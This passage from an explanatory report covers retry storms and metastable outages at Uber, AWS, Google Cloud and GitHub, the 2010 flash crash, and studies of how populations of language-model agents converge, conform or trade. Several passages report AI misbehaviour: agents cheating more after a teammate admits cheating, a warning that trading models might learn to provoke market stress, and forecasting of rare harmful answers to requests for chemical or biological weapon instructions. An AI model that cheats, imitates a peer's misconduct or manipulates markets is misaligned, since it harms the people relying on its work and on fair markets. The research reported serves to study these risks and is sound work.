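| Three retries | 250 | 64 | 15 |
| One retry | 500 | 8 | 125 |
| Budget of 10% | 909 | 1.33 | 751 |
| Budget of 10%, used only by the layer next to the fault | 909 | 1.1 | 909 |

These are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. In *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, Adedeji reports a smaller effect, with retries multiplying the load on a database by 2.4. Even that increase would reduce the safe load in the table to about 417 requests per second.

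Backoff can also cause overlapping retries if it lasts longer than the caller's timeout. Suppose a backend waits one, two and four seconds between its four attempts to reach a database, while the frontend waits only five seconds for the backend. The frontend times out and retries, which starts a second series of attempts before the backend has finished the first. To prevent this, engineers can send the frontend's deadline with the request, so the backend stops when the frontend is no longer waiting.

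### Uber's error ownership

*How Uber Protects Against Retry Storms* (September 2026) describes a system based on the idea in the last row of the table. Uber's engineers found that retry budgets helped individual services, but people had to set them by hand and could not see how retries multiplied across a long chain of services.

In a chain where service A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D, a failure in D causes C to retry and then return an error to B. The error doesn't show whether C itself failed or is passing on a failure from D, so B retries as well, and so does A. With one retry each, D receives eight times its normal traffic when it is least able to handle it.

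Under Uber's design, each service claims only the errors that it originates, and a caller retries only claimed errors. D claims its error, so C may retry. C passes the error on without claiming it, so B and A do not retry. With a 10% budget, D then receives at most 1.1 times its normal traffic instead of 1.33 times. Skipping the retries from A and B does little harm, because C has already retried. Uber built this into its shared infrastructure because its services and the connections between them change too often for each team to maintain rules for translating errors.

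Uber's *Driving innovation at scale* reports that error ownership stopped an estimated 9.5 million unnecessary requests during an outage in November 2025. The average reach of a retry storm fell from 20 services to two. The drop in reach is more informative, because the number of requests stopped depends on how many clients would otherwise have sent. Neither figure measures how often the system prevented a lasting failure. Error ownership also needs a rule for timeouts, since a server too overloaded to reply cannot mark the error as its own.

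### AWS, October 2025: one backlog after another

During AWS's outage of October 2025, engineers had to apply several of these defences by hand. They limited new work and restarted machines, which ended the collapse of the program that manages the physical servers. This was only the start of the recovery, as the following times from AWS show (Pacific time, 20 October).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
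| 2:25 a.m. | The database is reachable again, but the server manager is overloaded |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarts |
| 5:28 a.m. | All servers are registered, and delayed network settings start to go out |
| 6:21 a.m. | The program that distributes these settings falls behind |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrive on time again |
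| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
| 1:50 p.m. | Customers can start virtual machines normally |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

Clearing the first backlog created a second one. Once the servers were registered, AWS could start virtual machines again, but both the new machines and those that had changed during the outage needed network settings. The program that distributes these settings had hours of work waiting, so new machines started without a working connection.

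This disrupted the health checks that remove faulty machines from AWS's load balancers. The checks could not reach new machines whose network settings had not arrived, so the system removed those machines, then restored them when a later check succeeded. The repeated switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which removed still more capacity, including working machines. AWS reports that turning off the failover resolved the connection errors, an hour before network settings were arriving on time again.

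The limits also caused errors for many customers who tried to start a virtual machine after 5:28, when AWS was still restricting requests. At Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, engineers were able to prioritise tasks for which a caller was waiting and hold back those that could wait.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: restarting everything at once

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud stopped the original fault in less than an hour, but its largest regions took much longer to recover. The program that failed was Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud is allowed and within the customer's quota. According to Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had released a new version to every region in stages after 29 May. Its faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared,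 and none did during the rollout.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. The database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began to crash in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used an existing switch to disable the new code everywhere.

Smaller regions recovered first. In larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database table they all had to read. Google calls this a "herd effect" and acknowledges that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff. In us-central1, the largest case, engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. The region recovered after up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's wording suggests this is the total time, while ITPro's *Google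 pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* counts it from the end of the 40 minutes.

Backoff was the right defence here because the number of restarting copies was limited. If they had spread their attempts over a longer period, the table could have served them all. It is unclear whether the overload was metastable, since engineers intervened before anyone could see if it would end by itself.

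Google also plans to let requests through when a check in Service Control fails. This removes one way for a fault to spread, but Hochstein points out that any such choice trades security for availability. Letting a few customers exceed a quota for an hour may be acceptable, but letting requests bypass a check on who may read private data would not be.

### Can a defence sustain a failure?

Every defence adds new code, which has its own faults. Hochstein considers the systems that engineers add for reliability one of the permanent risks to cloud software, because they make it more complex. AWS's failover, for example, was meant to protect customers but instead removed working machines.

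Another safety measure had set off the outage. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates the database's address, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. One copy was delayed and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy, which was cleaning up old data, then deleted the old set and left the database with no address.

Google adds that code often doesn't work if it rarely runs, and defences against overload rarely run. A complicated load-shedding system may start at the wrong moment or create a feedback loop. Brooker similarly objects to any rule that changes during an overload, because it gives the system an extra mode of behaviour that engineers seldom see and find hard to reason about. A circuit breaker adds such a mode.

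Some defences are simple and always active. A server with a short queue applies the same limit under normal load as during an overload. A 10% retry budget limits the extra load from retries to 10%, whether the trigger is a broken cable, a faulty release or a burst of traffic, so engineers do not have to predict the trigger. AWS's repairs include limits of this kind. One will restrict how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, which limits the damage from a mistaken health check. Another will admit work according to queue length.

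This is a good answer for the loops that a limit covers, but engineers still need to know which loops are possible, because a retry budget won't help with an emptied cache and a limit on failover won't reduce retries. Fixed limits can also waste capacity or become outdated. Uber replaced fixed limits on its databases with a system that responds to several signs of overload, and 99th-percentile latency fell by about 70%. The more complicated defence was better in daily use, but the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in a rare failure.

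Engineers can reduce that uncertainty by using their defences regularly. Google recommends keeping a few servers close to overload so that their emergency code runs often, and giving engineers a quick way to turn off complicated defences. AWS is adding tests of the recovery process that collapsed in October 2025 despite earlier large-scale tests.

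## What happens when many AI agents share one service or market?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. Its requests reach a server much as a person's do, but one person can run many agents at once, and they can work through the night. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, was overloaded several times in August 2026 as agents' use of it grew quickly.

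### How much of GitHub's load comes from agents?

GitHub has not published a figure for AI agents' share of its traffic. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) attributes the pressure on its systems to growth in commits, or saved changes to code, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month since April, but it does not mention AI agents.

GitHub began increasing its capacity tenfold in October 2025, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its current scale. It had been more direct about the cause in the spring, when it named a rapid change in how people build software as the main driver and wrote that work with agents had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December. If commits kept doubling every four months, a thirtyfold increase in capacity would be enough for about 20 months.

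The best public evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other programmers can review. Agents started 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026), which draws on GitHub's annual report. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that agents account for at least 55% of the growth in pull requests over those six months. Pull requests that agents didn't start also increased, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million.

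A share of pull requests does not measure a share of load, however, because one pull request may start a single short test and another may start hundreds of long ones. Repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) with a settings file for agents had eight times as many commits on average, but this may be because busy projects are more likely to use agents. The commit counts are also hard to compare. GitHub's engineers reported 7.38 billion for September, two and a half times the figure in the August account, and the company may have counted them differently.

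### Seventeen August: two retry loops

The outage of 17 August began when traffic reached a new peak at a data centre in the central United States. GitHub (2026) traces it to a sidecar, a helper program that handles network traffic for the service it runs beside. The sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's system for adding capacity did not respond, because it monitored the service but not the sidecar. The overload then spread until four load balancers reached their own limits, which slowed the system that checks users' identities. About 20% of web requests and half of some downloads failed.

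Retries inside GitHub added to the load on the balancers. When engineers paused the software on the four saturated machines, most services recovered immediately, and by 16:36 UTC most of the site was working.

The service that issues temporary credentials for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, did not fully recover until 21:02. Slow replies had exposed a bug that made VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, send many extra requests after a failure. Traffic to the service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000. Under the retry condition, the service would have been safe from this loop only if its capacity had been more than ten times its normal load.

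GitHub's engineers could not repair VS Code on users' computers during the outage, so they had to break the loop from the server's side (Hochstein, 2026, *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*). They reduced GitHub's own retries, refused requests for credentials with a response that did not trigger the bug, and then readmitted traffic gradually.

The long delay after the rest of the site had recovered fits the definition of a metastable failure. However, the retry loop came from ordinary program code, not from a language model's output. GitHub does not separate people using Copilot from agents working alone, so the outage shows what a faulty client can do at this scale but little about how agents behave. GitHub also mentions scraping attacks, in which programs copy data in bulk, but does not say who ran them.

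### A harmless release that caused an outage

GitHub's outage of 6 August began with a routine release to GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as testing new code. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the other sites became overloaded when its traffic moved to them. Engineers rolled the release back and confirmed that its contents were harmless. GitHub (2026) reports that the incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

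A canary that compares old and new software cannot detect this danger, because both versions work equally well. Suppose a service has four equal sites and a release temporarily removes half the capacity of one, leaving 87.5% of the total. The release is safe if the service is normally 80% busy but causes an overload if it is 90% busy. When load doubles in four months, the same release procedure that has worked many times can become dangerous.

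Another loop appeared during recovery. The machines that run jobs received some jobs that GitHub had already cancelled and kept retrying them instead of taking valid work, so the backlog grew. Engineers had to fix the software before they could clear the backlog.

On 26 August, a burst of events arrived at the daily peak and saturated a database that GitHub Actions needs. Switching to another copy of the database helped only partly. Engineers limited incoming work, but their first limit was slightly too high to protect the database, and they later had to raise the limit slowly by hand. GitHub acknowledges that its shared systems had not kept up with the growth of Actions. Two other incidents that month began with failures at outside suppliers.

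### Is more capacity the answer?

GitHub described the outages of 6 and 17 August as capacity failures "at their core" and has added more than three million processor cores. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who wrote about overload protection at Google, rejects this diagnosis in a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Forero Cuervo argues that any large system will have some overloaded part, so the real fault is that GitHub's system collapses when demand exceeds capacity. It should refuse the least important requests, clients should not retry them, and one customer's overload should not affect the others.

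The credential service supports this objection, because its traffic rose tenfold while the underlying demand did not. More servers would have helped only if GitHub had bought enough to handle the retries too. The objection is weaker for Actions, where the number of real jobs was growing. Load shedding could have kept the service running, but many users would still have waited for their jobs. Isolating one customer with thousands of agents also does little to handle growth spread over millions of customers.

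GitHub is introducing retry budgets and plans an automatic circuit breaker for Actions. It reports that better overload protection for Git, the system that stores versions of code, reduced the longest delays by 78% while the service handled 6.4% more traffic.

### Do agents work at the same time?

Agents could cause more trouble than the same number of people if they retried more persistently or acted at the same moments. GitHub's accounts of the August outages don't include measurements of either behavior.

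Public pull requests that carry an agent's mark made up 32.5% of the sample in Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) in late September. Their number is only 2.1% lower at weekends than on weekdays, which suggests that a service used mainly by agents would have fewer of the quiet periods in which an overloaded system can recover. GitHub has not reached that point, since the number of jobs in Actions still dips every week.

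It is easier to find plans for agents to work in parallel than measurements of the load they create. GitHub is building storage that will let thousands of agents send changes to one repository at once. Its Copilot app can already run agents on several repositories in parallel (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub Universe*). Such agents compete for the same service but mostly do not respond to one another, whereas agents in a market do, because every trade can change the price the others see.

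### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders caused sudden trouble in this way long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

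Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a further fall. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

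High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began to sell too, often to one another. The regulators call this a "hot-potato" effect. It raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program begins to sell |
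| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

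A rule limiting the program's sales to 9% of trading volume would let it sell about 2,400 more contracts after traders passed 27,000 among themselves, even though hardly any of those 27,000 had gone to buyers who kept them. Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb, just as the number of requests a server receives is a poor measure of its goodput.

The pause worked somewhat like load shedding, because it stopped new orders from adding to the pressure and gave buyers time to return. But it applied only to the E-Mini. Many firms had switched off their automated trading in individual shares when prices moved too far, which left almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a cent or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

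### The dispute over the cause

CME, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected that the fund's order was a small share of the volume and that the fund sold more than half of the order while prices were rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with the second claim, because the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause, which left more than half to sell afterward. The order could still have contributed to the fall, because the program sold those 35,000 contracts just before the price reached its lowest point.

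*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compares trading on 6 May with trading on the three previous days. High-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. The researchers conclude that these traders did not cause the crash, but that their usual way of trading made it worse. A test of one of their trading programs on an ordinary day would have found nothing unusual, because the harm came from applying the same rules under different conditions.

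In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, but the plea does not settle how much his orders contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) finds that Sarao's orders were unlikely to have caused the crash and instead attributes it to the fund's large order in an already nervous market.

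These accounts disagree mainly about which trigger to blame. As with Facebook's network cables, removing one trigger might have left the market vulnerable to others.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study agents based on language models. In their experiments, 100 agents acted for customers and 300 for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared offers and paid. The researchers tested models from OpenAI and Google as well as smaller open models.

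The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search presented them with good options. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as a better offer did. This bias cannot appear in a test with one business, because the models have only one offer to consider. In a crowded market, it would reward businesses for replying quickly instead of improving their offers.

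Customers' results also got worse when each search returned up to 100 businesses instead of three. This effect comes from the number of options one agent sees, so it does not show what would happen if the number of customers grew from 100 to a million. Newer models may also search more thoroughly.

### Do trading agents copy one another?

If every agent buys or sells because the others do, prices can rise or fall far beyond what the available information justifies. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models copy one another in this way, using a laboratory task that earlier researchers had used with finance professionals. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value, saw what previous participants had done, and chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The models relied more on their own hints than people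 did and copied others less. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd if that was the best choice.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. In a market where groups of people usually produce a bubble, language models mostly traded close to the asset's true value. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

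This last finding matters because traders can act alike without imitating one another. Two copies of a model that receive the same news and instructions may both sell without either seeing what the other does. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) warns of this risk. The study's agents traded in one simulated market with different assigned strategies, such as seeking undervalued shares or following trends. They followed their instructions closely, so similar instructions could produce similar trades.

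Similarity between agents' decisions matters more as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of n agents buys or sells one share, with equal probability. If they decide independently, the typical gap between purchases and sales is about √n, or 10 shares for 100 agents and 1,000 for a million. If each pair of agents' decisions has a correlation of 0.01, the typical gap is √(n + 0.01n(n − 1)). For 100 agents this is 14 shares, which is hard to distinguish from 10 in a small test. For a million agents it is about 100,000 shares, 100 times the gap for independent agents.

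The three trading studies tested how models decide but did not measure how price swings change as thousands of agents join. Their results suggest that shared habits of judgement are a bigger concern than deliberate copying.

### What financial authorities expect

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using similar AI models or data could take similar positions and then sell at the same time under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Bank described both as risks that could develop as firms give AI more control over trading, and said AI could also make markets more efficient.

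The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from large economies, listed market correlations among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in November 2024. In October 2025, it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. Regulators who don't know which firms rely on the same models cannot easily tell whether simultaneous selling comes from shared software or from a shared reaction to bad news.

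The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that investment funds that describe themselves as AI-driven replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds typically took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF interprets as a possible sign of herding. However, these funds predate current language models, and almost every investor had reason to trade more that month. The IMF also advises exchanges to review their trading pauses, because rules designed for slower markets may take effect too late.

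## Do large groups of language models behave differently from single models?

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to millions of people. Such a trial can miss an answer that appears only once in a million requests. It can miss how similar the model's answers to different users are, because testers usually judge one answer at a time. It can also miss behaviour that arises only when copies of the model respond to each other, as trading agents do in a market. Rare answers and similar answers don't depend on copies interacting, so they are easier to study in a small trial.

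### Rare answers at high volume

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of finding one, but ten million requests will almost certainly produce several. If the test finds none, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3% (by the 3/n rule), so there could still be up to 30,000 dangerous answers in ten million requests.

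*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. The paper calls the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour the request's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure this probability even if the model refused every request in the test, by generating many answers to each request or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.

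Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log Q(n)). The statistics of extreme values suggest that for large n the scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In effect, each tenfold increase in n divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast is then 4.5 for one request in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. A value of 3.4 corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 2,400.

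The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. Low forecasts give developers false confidence, and this method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

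The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, but attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests a popular model receives.

In this setting the risk grows smoothly with the number of requests, without a threshold. One request doesn't affect the next, so the risk ends when the developer withdraws the model. That may not be true of agents that read one another's messages, because a single rare answer can change the requests that other agents receive.

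### Similar answers for separate users

People who never meet can write very similar text if they use the same model. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote without help, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one idea, and others for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* reports that access to five AI ideas raised stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included their chances of publication, by 9.0%. But access to even one idea raised a story's similarity to the others by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, or about 11% of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains but together they produce a narrower range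 of stories.

Scoring each story separately cannot show that the stories are alike, because similarity is a property of pairs. If a model gave 100 writers the same excellent idea, every story could earn top marks even though the collection would be repetitive. A small trial is enough to detect this if testers compare the stories with each other, since 1,000 users provide almost 500,000 pairs. Adding more users does not help if testers still score one story at a time.

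However, they must compare assisted stories with each other. If 1% of writers use the model, only one pair of stories in 10,000 consists of two assisted stories, by the same f × f rule as for faults between two changed machines. The variety of all published stories would therefore barely change until many more writers used the model.

Switching to another company's model may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models, and they report 25 of those models in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to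 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to one question should be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas and found that 20–32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models are more alike than people are.

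Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models, and 80% of the models' metaphors for time still compared it to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and different prompts produced more variety.

None of these experiments showed a threshold in the number of users or tested whether people's writing stays similar after they stop using AI.

### A preference that appears only in groups

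*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) provides the clearest evidence of an effect that occurs only when models interact. It uses the naming game, which researchers had used to study how people come to share a word for something.

In each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from the same list without seeing each other's choice. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ. An agent remembers its last five turns but has no information that it belongs to a group. No reward depends on what the whole group does.

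Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, they did so within 15 rounds of 24 turns each. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds.

The researchers then offered only the letters Q and M. An agent with an empty memory chose each about half the time, but most groups settled on M. To test how firmly groups held to a letter, the researchers started other groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other.

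| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The result for Claude is weak because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The two newer Llama models chose M in every group.

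The preference for M comes from how agents respond to their record of past turns. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed first with M and then with Q chooses M next 85% of the time. If it failed with Q first and then M, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the agent treated the letters alike. As more agents choose M, more of them succeed with it and keep choosing it.

A single agent therefore has the tendency, but a test with an empty memory cannot reveal it. Two letters and five remembered turns allow only 1,365 possible records, so testers could try them all. They could not do this for an agent that remembers months of conversation.

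Critics suggested that the models might have learned the behaviour from descriptions of such games in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the naming game as a standard way to study conventions. The researchers had also repeated the experiment with random six-character names, and groups still favoured one of the two names. Training data may explain why the models coordinate so readily, but it is less likely to explain why groups favour one meaningless string over another.

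### How many agents can overturn a convention?

The group remained mixed until the share of committed agents passed a threshold, above which everyone switched. The threshold ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, compared with about 25% in an earlier experiment with people. Most of these figures are based on ten runs, and those for Llama 3 on three. The researchers did not test whether the same percentages hold in much larger groups.

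They also left the committed agents in place, so they did not test whether a new convention outlasts the agents that imposed it. It probably would for three of the models, because in a separate test without committed agents, groups of those models that began in agreement on either letter kept it. But groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began with Q switched to M at once.

### From 24 agents to 10,000

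In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied larger groups without running thousands of models at once. They measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible record, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. For small groups, the simulations closely matched runs with the real models.

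Across four models and eleven word pairs, larger groups favoured one word more strongly, until every group that agreed chose the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000. For one word pair, GPT-4o groups chose the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown and 100% at the largest.

Larger groups are more predictable because chance matters less. Suppose each agent independently has a 56% chance of leaning towards M. In a group of 25, a majority leans towards M about 73% of the time, but in a group of 1,001, this happens more than 99.9% of the time. The naming game is more complicated, but early luck similarly decides the outcome in many small groups and few large ones.

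A trial with a few agents can give the opposite result to a trial with many. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A few large Llama groups never agreed on a word. Flint and colleagues did not use the simulations to test whether a group's preference would persist if some agents received new instructions.

### Opinions that outlast their cause

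In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested persistence directly. They told an agent which of two opinions each of the other agents supported, then asked it to choose one of the two. They repeated this many times, one agent at a time, usually in groups of 50. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

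P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If everyone else supports the second opinion, it chooses the first only 3% of the time.

On average, a large group stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With these values, it can settle with about 99% of agents supporting the first opinion or about 97% supporting the second, even though every agent slightly prefers the first. It settles on the second if more than about 60% of agents support it at the start. When β is 2, the group can settle on either opinion as long as h is between about −0.27 and 0.27. If the preference is stronger than that, the group settles on the preferred opinion regardless of how many agents support it at the start.

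More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the trap for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To test whether a group would keep an opinion introduced by others, the researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On the choice between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the group adopted the stubborn agents' opinion and kept it after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For the most vulnerable pairs, the researchers report that stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group were enough.

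The paper calls these results "misalignment", meaning only that a group holds the opinion it would not normally choose. The agents had no memory, gave no reasons and saw only a list of votes. The starting point may matter less when agents exchange written messages. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that such groups usually agreed, and that the opinion they reached depended mainly on the subject and the models' own biases.

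*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that most models follow the majority less as the group grows, so beyond a certain size they no longer agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to the difficulty of counting votes in a long list. If so, the limit could disappear when models receive vote totals instead of a list, or when they get better at counting.

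De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite trend in three models given lists of up to 500 agents. The majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preferences weakened. For those sizes, they report only how single agents responded to a list, not how whole groups developed.

Agents can influence each other's actions as well as opinions, even in small groups. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in small teams, where one member said either that it had cheated on a task or that it had reported the problem honestly. The message about cheating increased cheating, and the message about honest reporting reduced it by more. Among DeepSeek agents that cheated, 36% called cheating normal after a teammate had said so, compared with 2% otherwise. GPT and Kimi agents had usually written their answer before the teammate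 spoke, so the message came too late to affect them. The smallest test that could detect this effect has two agents.

### Little influence on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents can post, comment and vote there, much as people do on Reddit. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there were fewer posts than agents, more than a million agents had probably never posted.

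Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no sign that the agents influenced one another. They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether each group was closer in meaning to the posts in the previous group that had received the most votes. Shuffling the votes at random gave the same result. An agent's writing also did not move towards a post it had commented on, when they compared its 20 posts before and after the comment. No agents stayed influential for long, and the variety of posts did not shrink after the first few days.

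*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced their communities' norms. Both conclusions could be true if agents adopt a community's style of posting but keep writing about their own subjects.

People also shape much of what happens on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that people got past the site's checks to run spam campaigns. So agents may behave alike because their owners gave them similar instructions. A study summarised in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that behaviour depended mainly on these files and little on social feedback. But some agents can edit their own files,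 so their behaviour can drift.

The contrast with the naming game may come from the information each agent receives before it acts. In the game, every agent receives its last five results and has a reason to match its partner. An agent on Moltbook may write its next post without receiving the votes on its previous one. If so, adding a million agents would not change what it posts.

Moltbook cannot show how group size affects behavior, because there is no smaller copy with the same agents. None of these studies removed a source of influence to see whether its effects lasted. Researchers could test for influence more directly by assigning votes at random and showing them to only some of the agents.

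## How far does the comparison between overload and AI populations hold?

Engineers already apply the word metastability to AI agents, but they usually mean agents that overload a computer. Those agents are clients, and the failure is an ordinary overload. It is harder to say whether a market of agents, a group of agents with a shared opinion, or people who rely on AI can also stay in a bad state after the original cause is gone.

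### Agents as clients

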